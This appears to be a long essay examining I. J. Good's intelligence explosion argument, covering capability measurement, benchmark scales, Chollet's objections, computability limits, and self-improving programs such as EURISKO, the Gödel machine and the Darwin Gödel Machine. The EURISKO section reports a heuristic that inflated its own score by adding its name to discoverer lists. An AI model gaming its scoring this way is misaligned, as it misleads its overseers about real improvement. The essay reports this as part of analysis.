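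Measuring capability instead requires deciding how much each ability counts. Suppose machine X scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in planning, while machine Y scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, Y leads by 72.5 to 70. If mathematics counts for two-thirds, X leads by about 77 to 72. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that any weighting is arbitrary because there are so many possible goals and environments. The paper expects AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. It points out that if nobody can rank such systems on a single scale, then whatever grows exponentially cannot be intelligence.

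Good's definition partly avoids this objection, because a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity ranks above them however the activities are weighted. But the definition provides no way to rank that machine against its successor, which might be better at some activities and worse at others.

One repair is to rank machines only by their ability to design machines. Chalmers shows that other abilities then need only a loose connection with design ability. For any level of scientific skill, for example, there has to be some level of design ability that guarantees it. The connection can be indirect, since a machine that is poor at medicine might be able to build one that is good at it. Good's argument would then need an extra premise about which abilities rise together. Chalmers suspects that enough of them would rise together, but he calls the extent an open question.

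### One history on several scales

Chess, with its logarithmic Elo ratings, shows why an agreed ranking is not enough. Behind each rating is a more basic quantity, a player's strength, which statisticians define so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths:

odds that A beats B = s_A / s_B

Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant

Imagine a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 rating points a year. Ignoring draws, its record would be:

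| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Every column describes the same games, but progress is linear in the rating and exponential in the odds, while the chance of winning nearly stops rising. Ord finds it unclear which description of chess programs is best. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same problem, because "10% more intelligent" means something only on a scale with a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

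Ord shows that a change of scale need not change whether growth is singular, meaning that it passes every finite level by some date. He calls two measures "similar" when growth without bound in either implies growth without bound in the other. A measure A and its logarithm are similar. If A passes every finite level by some date, log A does too by the same date, because log A passes a level c when A passes e^c, which is also finite. Researchers using the two measures would therefore agree on whether growth was singular. They could still disagree on whether it was exponential, because exponential growth in A is linear growth in log A.

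This agreement is of limited practical use. Let A equal 1 divided by the number of years left before the date. A year before, A is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0. A day before, A is 365 and the logarithm is 5.9. A second before, A is over 31 million and the logarithm is only about 17. Both go to infinity at the date, but an engineer who plotted the logarithm would see a much smaller rise. Ord expects any real process to leave such a curve before the date, so the choice of scale still matters over the range that anyone could observe.

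Some measures of the same progress behave very differently. Engineers often record the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its reliability climbs steadily from 90% to 100% over ten years. Meanwhile, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 after five years, to 100 after nine, and to 1,000 about five weeks before the end. At ten years it is infinite, because the machine has stopped making mistakes at this one kind of task. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics for a singularity that comes from how something is measured rather than from the thing itself.

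A change of scale can also turn Chalmers's halving series into an explosion. Each generation in the series roughly halves the remaining distance to the ceiling of about 121.4. Measured as 1 divided by that distance, capability nearly doubles with every generation, without end. The appropriate scale depends on whether the last small improvements matter. They might matter enormously in an autopilot but hardly at all in a program that suggests ideas for experiments.

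Good's argument calls for comparing machines by how much each contributes to building its successor. Engineers can measure part of this contribution without a theory of intelligence by recording how much the successor cost and how long it took to build. The time is especially useful because, under Ord's growth theorem, singular growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

### What benchmark scores leave out

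Computer scientists mostly sidestep these questions by collecting tasks into a benchmark and counting how many a system completes. Systems soon reach full marks, so no single benchmark covers many years of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks together with one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, with 50% where capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted C_m, D_b and α_b to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so they set the zero at the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. They also fixed the unit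 by convention. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5's is 2.65, but the ratio between them isn't meaningful because the zero is arbitrary.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture all of a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that goes beyond text. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the number into four. It estimates that in summer 2026 models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence.

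The problem from chess arises here too. The best models' scores rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues found that their scale closely follows the logarithm of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, so the same linear rise corresponds to a horizon that grows more than sevenfold each year. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* treats the two graphs as the same graph with a rescaled axis, and argues that neither measures capability itself. It adds that benchmark designers write new tests to tell the latest models apart, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the speed of progress.

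Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated recently depends partly on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check either.

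Developers can check code and mathematics automatically, by running a program or comparing a final answer, and reward the model when it is right. No such test exists for a choice of research question or a piece of political advice, and Ord suggests that performance on such tasks may level off even with unlimited compute. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this on small language models. Training with an automatic answer-checker improved mathematics and code, but gains on open-ended requests soon levelled off. Training with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, brought larger gains on open-ended requests and did nearly as well on mathematics. Developers therefore have a way past the plateau, but they have to trust the reward model's scores. The experiments also covered only single replies, not work like research that takes months.

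AI research includes both tasks that tests can score and tasks that they can't score in advance. When a researcher removes repeated documents from the training text, tests can show whether the network improved. But she couldn't have scored her hunch that the repeats were worth investigating until she had used compute to run the experiment. A machine with top marks in coding might do all of the programming and still choose poor experiments. Benchmarks can show that machines surpass people at many activities, but Good's definition requires them to do so at all activities, and the untested ones include part of the work of designing AI systems.

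### Chollet's case against the isolated mind

Chollet had attacked the hypothesis itself in an essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems, so improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not make a factory produce more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2017), published a passage-by-passage reply by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" for a machine that starts the improvement loop.

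Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and wrote that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky answered that the real world presents only the orderly problems among all the possible ones. He used coins to illustrate this. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession, after M heads and N tails, gives the next head a chance of

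(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule starts by giving heads a probability of one-half and moves towards the right figure for a coin with any bias. If a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on one-third, whereas a person can also notice the pattern. Each predictor works on more kinds of sequence than the one before, so one method can be more general than another even though none works on everything. Yudkowsky is right that the theorem sets no useful limit on machines in this world, but his ranking does not measure the size of the steps between predictors.

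Chollet argued that body and upbringing matter to intelligence. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and pointed out that feral children do not acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He also argued that needing some experience does not mean needing decades of it, and his main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human play at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself.

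Yudkowsky draws more from the Go example than it supports. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs from compute alone, whereas a system that designs AI has to train and test real networks. Chollet's feral child is also a poor comparison for current systems. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models start with much of the culture that the child lacked.

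Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between people are weak evidence about a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster. Similarly, the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets does not show that people cannot. In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains an individual's influence, but he thought that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would speed up science. In that case, research could accelerate without any machine being more intelligent than a person.

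The most damaging objection to Good in Chollet's essay is that no individual could build a human-level AI, because that takes a civilisation with its books, computers and mathematics. Chollet argued that a single AI could not build its own superior for the same reason. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a similar line between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. If designing machines requires techne, Good's third step fails as he wrote it, because a machine can surpass every engineer without surpassing the company that employs them.

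Yudkowsky replied that people combine their intelligence badly when they work in groups. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under four chess masters. A machine might therefore do better on a problem than a whole civilisation, even with less brainpower than the civilisation's members have in total. Yet Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents, so the game does not show what a mind can do without such a culture. An AI system does not have to work without one, since it can use its makers' code, papers and chips. Chollet's argument implies that the loop depends on those resources, and is perhaps slower, but does not show that it is impossible.

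### An explosion made of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also start from the idea that intelligence is social, but they expect an explosion to come from it. They consider the idea of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". In their account, earlier explosions happened when individuals formed new kinds of group. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let people build on knowledge they had not worked out themselves, and writing and bureaucracy extended this further. For example, Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribe who kept the accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy.

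Evans and colleagues take their AI evidence from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that these models' written reasoning resembles a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems rose. Other models developed the style without instruction when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. Evans and colleagues expect the same pattern on a larger scale, with intelligence growing "like a city" as AI agents copy themselves, divide up tasks and recombine the results alongside billions of people.

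The debates take place inside a single network, so they show that disagreement helps reasoning, but not that separate minds or people must take part. One company could own every agent in a society of agents. Yudkowsky had remarked in his reply to Chollet that it matters little whether one imagines a hundred agents or one, as long as they behave coherently from the outside. The historical cases don't settle how fast an intelligence explosion would be, since writing and bureaucracy took centuries to develop. When Evans and colleagues write that the explosion is "already here", they mean that people and AI systems already reason together in new ways, which is a weaker claim than Good's.

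In the view of Evans and colleagues, a changing population of machines and people would take the place of Good's ultraintelligent machine. The loop could still run, because a group of agents can design better agents or better ways of working together. Engineers would then have to measure the output of the whole group, and a better model would matter only to the extent that it raised that output. If people kept essential roles, their working speed would limit how short a generation could become, and the machine would not be the last invention people need to make. Good's condition that the machine be docile would change too. Evans and colleagues propose to govern the agents as societies govern people, through institutions with defined roles, like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom, and through AI systems that check one another.

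## What the theory of computation says about machines that build better machines

Whether the designer is one machine or a society of agents, it is a computer, and mathematicians have proved that there are things no computer can do. Some critics of Good's argument think these results rule out an intelligence explosion, or at least make one unlikely.

### Can a weaker machine create a stronger one?

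The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a short mathematical objection to its account of the argument. According to the entry, it is well known that a machine at one level of computing power "cannot possibly create another machine at a higher level". The entry gives no proof, only the example that a linear-bounded automaton cannot create a Turing machine.

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square and, following the rules, writes a symbol there, moves left or right, and changes its internal state. A linear-bounded automaton works the same way, but its tape is only as long as its input, or some fixed multiple of that length, so it runs out of room on some problems that a Turing machine can solve.

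The objection is correct if "create" means "simulate". An automaton with a short tape cannot follow every step of a machine that fills a much longer one. But designing a machine means writing down its description, which for a Turing machine is a table of rules. An automaton can print that table if its tape has room for it. The table can even be that of a universal Turing machine, which, as Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, runs any other Turing machine by fetching and executing instructions stored on its tape. Some universal machines need only a few dozen rules. Although someone else would have to supply the tape, a weak automaton could therefore print the design of the most powerful kind of machine in the theory, just as Turing described a machine with unlimited memory using a finite brain and a finite amount of paper.

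Similarly, an AI system that helps write its successor's training code does not have to run the successor in its own memory, because the company developing it can use more chips.

The levels also have little to do with degrees of intelligence. A beginner's chess program and a champion's can run on the same laptop, so the theory puts them in the same class. It also puts two programs that sort a million names in the same class, even if one is much faster. One program compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, which takes about 20 million. The second is 25,000 times as efficient, but both compute the same thing. Nothing in the hierarchy of machines prevents a system that uses the slow method from discovering the fast one. Successive AI systems also differ within a single class, so the encyclopedia's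 objection does not apply to them.

### Judging a rewrite

A machine that improves itself has to choose between possible changes, but no procedure can always tell a better program from a worse one. This follows from Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, someone could write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so H would be wrong about it.

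The same difficulty arises in judging whether a rewrite improves an AI system. Suppose the system gets a certain problem wrong, and a proposed rewrite first runs some other program, P, and then prints the right answer. The rewrite is better than the original if P stops, but not if P runs forever, because then it never answers. A procedure that could judge every such rewrite could also tell whether every P stops, which no procedure can do.

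Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observes that people nevertheless knew how most well-designed programs worked. He thinks neural networks are different because, for the most part, researchers can only look at their inputs and outputs.

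However, checking inputs and outputs is often enough. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every program when running time is unlimited, but an engineer usually has one rewrite to check and a deadline. She can run the old and new versions on 1,000 tasks each, with a ten-minute limit per task, in at most two weeks on one computer. If the tasks are a random sample of the work she cares about and the new version fails none of them, she can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 0.3% of such tasks. She learns much less about how it handles other kinds of task.

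She can also get a proof for some programs. The language models that Bursuc and colleagues tested wrote thousands of programs with proofs of correctness, and the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. But the theory rules out a guarantee that a self-improving system can recognise every improvement. It may reject good changes, and if it relies on tests, it may also adopt bad ones. Keeping the old version limits the damage if someone notices the fault.

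### Problems beyond every computer

The hierarchy of machines would matter more if human minds ranked above Turing machines in it, a possibility that Bringsjord and his co-authors raised against Chalmers. The best-known argument for this possibility is the physicist Roger Penrose's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof available to people. A mathematician who sees F can reason that, if F describes her, it never proves anything false, and neither does F′, which is F with the added statement that F describes her. By a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, there is then a true sentence that F′ cannot prove. She can see that this sentence is true, so F must leave out something she can do.

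The weak point is her certainty that her own reasoning contains no errors. Without that certainty, she has no grounds for asserting the sentence, and a machine in her position would be no worse off. Even if people do have such an extra power, it has not kept them ahead of machines in mathematics. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and then, within days, a proof of a central conjecture in complexity theory.

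Theorists have also described machines more powerful than Turing's. One type receives "advice" with each input, a string of symbols that depends only on the input's length and may be impossible for any program to compute. With the right advice, such a machine can determine which programs stop. For programs of a given length, the advice specifies the one that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs this program alongside the one being tested. If the tested program is still running when the specified one stops, it will never stop. More advice allows a machine to solve more problems, so in theory there is an endless series of increasingly powerful machines.

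But nobody knows how to obtain the advice. Among the simplest Turing machines with five internal states, the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one machine runs for more than 10^2879 steps before stopping. The longest run grows faster with the number of states than any computable function, so even exponentially faster computers could not settle which machines eventually stop by running them and waiting.

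A machine that did a century of human research in a week would contradict no theorem, since it would only be doing faster what people could do eventually. The theory of computation would give a strong reason to think that no machine will achieve superintelligence if the term meant solving problems that people cannot solve even in principle, but Good and Chalmers did not define it that way.

### Walsh, Yampolskiy and hard problems

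Many problems are computable but take too long. Toby Walsh made this one of his six arguments in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He did not doubt that machines would surpass people, which in 2017 he expected within 30 or 40 years, but he did doubt that exponential growth in their intelligence would follow. Besides his objection that intelligence at a task differs from the ability to improve it, he argued that:

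- Speed alone is not enough, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.
- Human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason to expect a tipping point there.
- Gains may diminish, or problems may become harder faster than machines become better at them.
- Intelligence may have limits, whether from physics or from regularities like the one that seems to hold human social groups to between 100 and 250 stable relationships.

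In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy answered each of Walsh's arguments. He pointed out that nobody has tested a dog that thinks thousands of times faster, and that a processor too slow to recognise live speech can do so once engineers speed it up. He defended the human threshold by noting that a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. This defence is weak because the earliest general-purpose computers could do so too, given enough memory, and no intelligence explosion followed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) judged Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive".

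Walsh's argument from computational complexity is the most mathematical. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates the kind of problem it concerns with the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Problems whose solutions are easy to check form the class NP. Problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the problem's size, form the class P. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

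Suppose that solving a problem with n items takes 2^n steps, so that each added item doubles the cost. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, so it pays for only ten more items:

| Steps needed for n items | Largest n with about a trillion steps | Largest n after a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 40 | 50 |
| 2^(n/2) | 80 | 100 |
| n² | about 1 million | about 32 million |

Some methods take twice as long for each item added to the problem. If computers doubled in speed every year, such a method could handle only one more item each year in the same running time, so exponential growth in speed would bring only linear progress. Other methods scale even worse. If a program tries every possible order of 20 items, a thousandfold speed-up would let it handle only two more in the same time.

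The table also shows that moving from the first method to the second raises the limit from 40 items to 80. To reach 80 with the first method, a computer would have to be a trillion times as fast. In an earlier paper, which he quotes in his reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy argued that on the hardest problems any gains would come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence, but that is true only if nobody can find a better algorithm.

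In the reply, Yampolskiy accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but he denies that a superintelligent machine would have to solve them, since many solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer, but he is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits set by computational complexity. Aaronson warns in the motto of his blog that quantum computers will not solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel.

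The best reply to Walsh is that these complexity measures usually describe the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. Walsh acknowledged this and noted that much of AI consists of shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case. Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that someone who does not go looking for hard problems now rarely meets one that a computer cannot solve. Building AI systems is an example. Deciding whether even a three-neuron network can fit a given set of examples is among the hardest problems in NP, yet engineers train networks with billions of parameters because those parameters only have to be good, not perfect.

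Mathematical proof is another example, since checking a formal proof is easy but finding one may take an enormous search. In 2022, Fortnow thought computer science was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years, which they did without anyone showing that P equals NP.

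Walsh also noted, correctly, that there are limits to how good the shortcuts can be. One example is the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible from a list, where each condition offers three ways of being true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share on every list, even when some choice of values would satisfy all the conditions. But this too is a limit on guarantees, and an algorithm can do much better on the lists that engineers actually meet.

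### What AI systems found in late 2026

People can also easily mistake a gap in human knowledge for a limit on machines. Linear programming is the problem of maximising a quantity such as a factory's profit when labour, steel and other inputs are limited, and when both the profit and the use of inputs depend linearly on how much the factory makes of each product. Mathematicians have long had methods that are efficient in a weak sense. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that, in the worst case, these methods need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

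The ninth of the mathematician Stephen Smale's problems for the twenty-first century was whether such an algorithm existed. Earlier progress came in special cases. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (2024) covered linear programs with at most two non-zero entries in each row, or in each column, of the table of constraints. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for all linear programs. Kalai (2026) describes this and several other AI results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

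The exponential time hypothesis had been refuted a month earlier. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition on a list like the one above. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. The argument from speed-ups depends on this kind of growth. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by a Claude model, whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c. OpenAI had announced another such algorithm the day before.

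This has changed the theory and practice of hard problems less than it might seem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for which the best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

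AI systems have also proved limits on efficient computation. Anthropic's complexity result concerns the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the table's size, so even a more intelligent machine could not find one. OpenAI's models also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which means the textbook version of the simplex method, a popular way of solving linear programs, cannot be efficient in the worst case. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited, since working versions of the method use tricks that the theorem does not cover.

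P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow did not expect AI to settle it soon. A proof that P and NP differ would confirm that some problems in NP have no algorithm that is efficient on every input, but it would not limit how well machines do on typical inputs or with approximate answers.

These results matter to Good's argument because AI systems found them. Inventing algorithms is part of designing machines, and AI systems have now done it where specialists had failed for decades. But a faster method for linear programming does not by itself make the next AI system better, so the results show evidence of research ability but not of a self-improvement loop.

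### The ceiling on a fixed machine

Theory rules out endless improvement on a fixed machine. A computer with M bits of memory can hold at most 2^M different programs. If a system replaces itself only with programs that score higher on some fixed measure, it can never return to an earlier program, so it must stop after fewer than 2^M replacements. It stops at the latest when it reaches the best program the machine can run, which is Russell's P_opt. Unlimited improvement would need ever more hardware, which physics also limits.

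On some tasks, programs are already close to the best possible performance. Researchers solved checkers (draughts) in 2007, so no later program can improve on the perfect play already found. The limit for general intelligence may be very far away. The number of different programs that fit in one megabyte has about 2.4 million digits, but that count doesn't show how much better the best one is than today's AI systems, how much each generation would gain, or how long it would take. Every theorem in this area is consistent with both a rapid explosion and a slow series of shrinking gains, and only experience with programs that improve other programs can help show which is more likely.

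## Programs that have improved programs

Programmers have long used programs to improve other programs, and a few programs have improved themselves. The extent of the gains depended on what the program could change and how its builders judged each change.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. Because it is a program, programmers can write it in the language it translates and then use it to translate its own code. Suppose a compiler takes 100 seconds to translate its own code, and its programmers then add a method that makes translated programs run in 20% less time.

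1. The old compiler translates the new code into compiler A. A contains the new method, but the old compiler produced A's instructions without it, so A still takes 100 seconds.
2. A translates the same code into compiler B. B contains the new method and has also benefited from it, so it takes 80 seconds.
3. B translates the same code, and the result is identical to B.

The last round brings no improvement because A and B follow the same translation rules, though at different speeds, and so produce the same instructions from the same code. Engineers use this to check compilers. The GNU Compiler Collection, a widely used set of compilers, can build itself in three stages, and a difference between the results of the last two is a sign of a bug.

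The compiler rewrites all of its own instructions, but each idea its authors have improves it only once, because running faster doesn't give it new translation rules.

### EURISKO

A program that could rewrite its own rules might avoid this limit. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built one called EURISKO in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His previous program, AM, had explored mathematics using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any concept that has very few examples. Starting from simple ideas about sets, AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, but then stopped finding interesting results. Lenat concluded that rules suited to sets were less useful for numbers, and that AM could not make new rules.

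He therefore gave EURISKO's heuristics the same format as its other concepts, so that one heuristic could alter, combine or delete others. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to something valuable. The standard for judging results came from outside the heuristics, for example from the outcome of a simulated battle.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget and an extensive set of rules. EURISKO designed fleets, tested them against one another in simulation and drew new design rules from the results. Lenat won the American championship with one of its fleets in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the game's rules. He had regularly checked the program's results and removed those that made no sense, and he gave himself about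 60% of the credit for the first win.

Because heuristics could edit one another, they could also interfere with the scoring. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. This raised its score without making the program any better at discovery.

Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later explained why the gains had been hard to sustain. AM's mathematical concepts were very short programs, and a small change to one of them often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics are longer, and most small changes to them produce nonsense. Lenat also came to believe that such programs needed a large stock of everyday knowledge, and in 1984 he began the Cyc project to write that knowledge down by hand. Most of the evidence about EURISKO comes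 from his accounts, which do not cleanly separate the program's work from his. They show that a program can improve some of its rules for improving, but give little indication of how far EURISKO would have gone without him.

### The Gödel machine

EURISKO could adopt a useless rule because a higher worth did not guarantee a real improvement. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that has such a guarantee, because it changes itself only after proving that the change will help. It works as follows:

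1. The designer supplies axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as true. They describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what is known about its environment, and what counts as a reward.
2. The designer also supplies a utility function to maximise. Usually this is the total reward r that the machine can expect from the present until the end of its life at time T:

   u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

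3. The starting code has two parts that share the computer's time. One deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for a program that would rewrite some of the machine's code, together with a proof about that rewrite.
4. The proof must establish that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
5. Once the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

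Before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code, it must prove that the rewrite is better than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. This allows Schmidhuber to prove that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its starting method of search. The machine therefore cannot get stuck at a point where every further small change makes it worse, as programs that accept any small gain can.

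The machine may replace almost any part of itself, even its axioms or its utility function, provided that the new version is provably better by the standard of the old one. If it has a lifetime of a hundred years, it might spend ten building faster hardware. But a machine that improves by its own standard does not always become more intelligent. In a world where repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

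The design is sound in theory but impractical, partly because the search takes so long. The searcher tests small programs that write proofs, and it gives less time to longer ones. Suppose that the programming language has K possible instructions, and that the shortest program able to write the required proof has L instructions and runs for f steps. In the simplest version, the searcher finds it after roughly

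f × K^L steps.

With K = 10, L = 20 and f = 1,000, that is 10^23 steps, or about three years on a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second. If L is 30, the same computer needs about 30 billion years. Schmidhuber proves that the search time grows no faster with the difficulty of the problem than the time taken by the best proof-writing program, but this result treats K^L as a constant, however large it is. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find the proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher.

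The axioms are the other obstacle. Schmidhuber notes that it may be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of a subroutine, since the machine does the same work in less time. Most useful changes to an AI system are harder to prove beneficial. For example, no one has axioms about human language from which to derive whether removing repeated documents from the training text will help. Some real improvements also have no proof at all, because of the limits that Gödel found in formal systems. The Gödel machine has therefore contributed a standard for self-improvement, but no record of gains from which to judge whether an explosion is likely.

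### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaced proof with testing, as in evolution, where nothing checks mutations in advance. They argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests might improve one coding assistant and confuse another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model.

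The program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that supplies the model with instructions, tools and a way of working. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. An agent may rewrite the code around the model, but the model itself, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays unchanged. Each round has four steps:

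1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be parents, and agents that already have many children are less likely. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks and has one child would therefore usually be a likelier choice than one that solves 40% and has seven.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a child.
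3. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python software. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Chance typically moves a score of 50% on 200 tasks by about 3.5 points, so it cannot explain the rise. The changes were ones a good software engineer might have made. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to handle the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one.

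Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the method to find out which parts mattered. In one, the starting agent made all the modifications, rather than the improved agents. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. The other version kept no archive and modified only the latest agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full method did better than both. The archive helped because the path to the best agent included two changes that lowered the score before later ones raised it.

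The comparison with a fixed designer matters most for Good's argument. It suggests that the modified agents were better at modifying agents, as well as at fixing other people's software. The modifications also continued to work when the researchers replaced the language model:

| Underlying model | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
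| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, from OpenAI | 23.0% | 33.0% |

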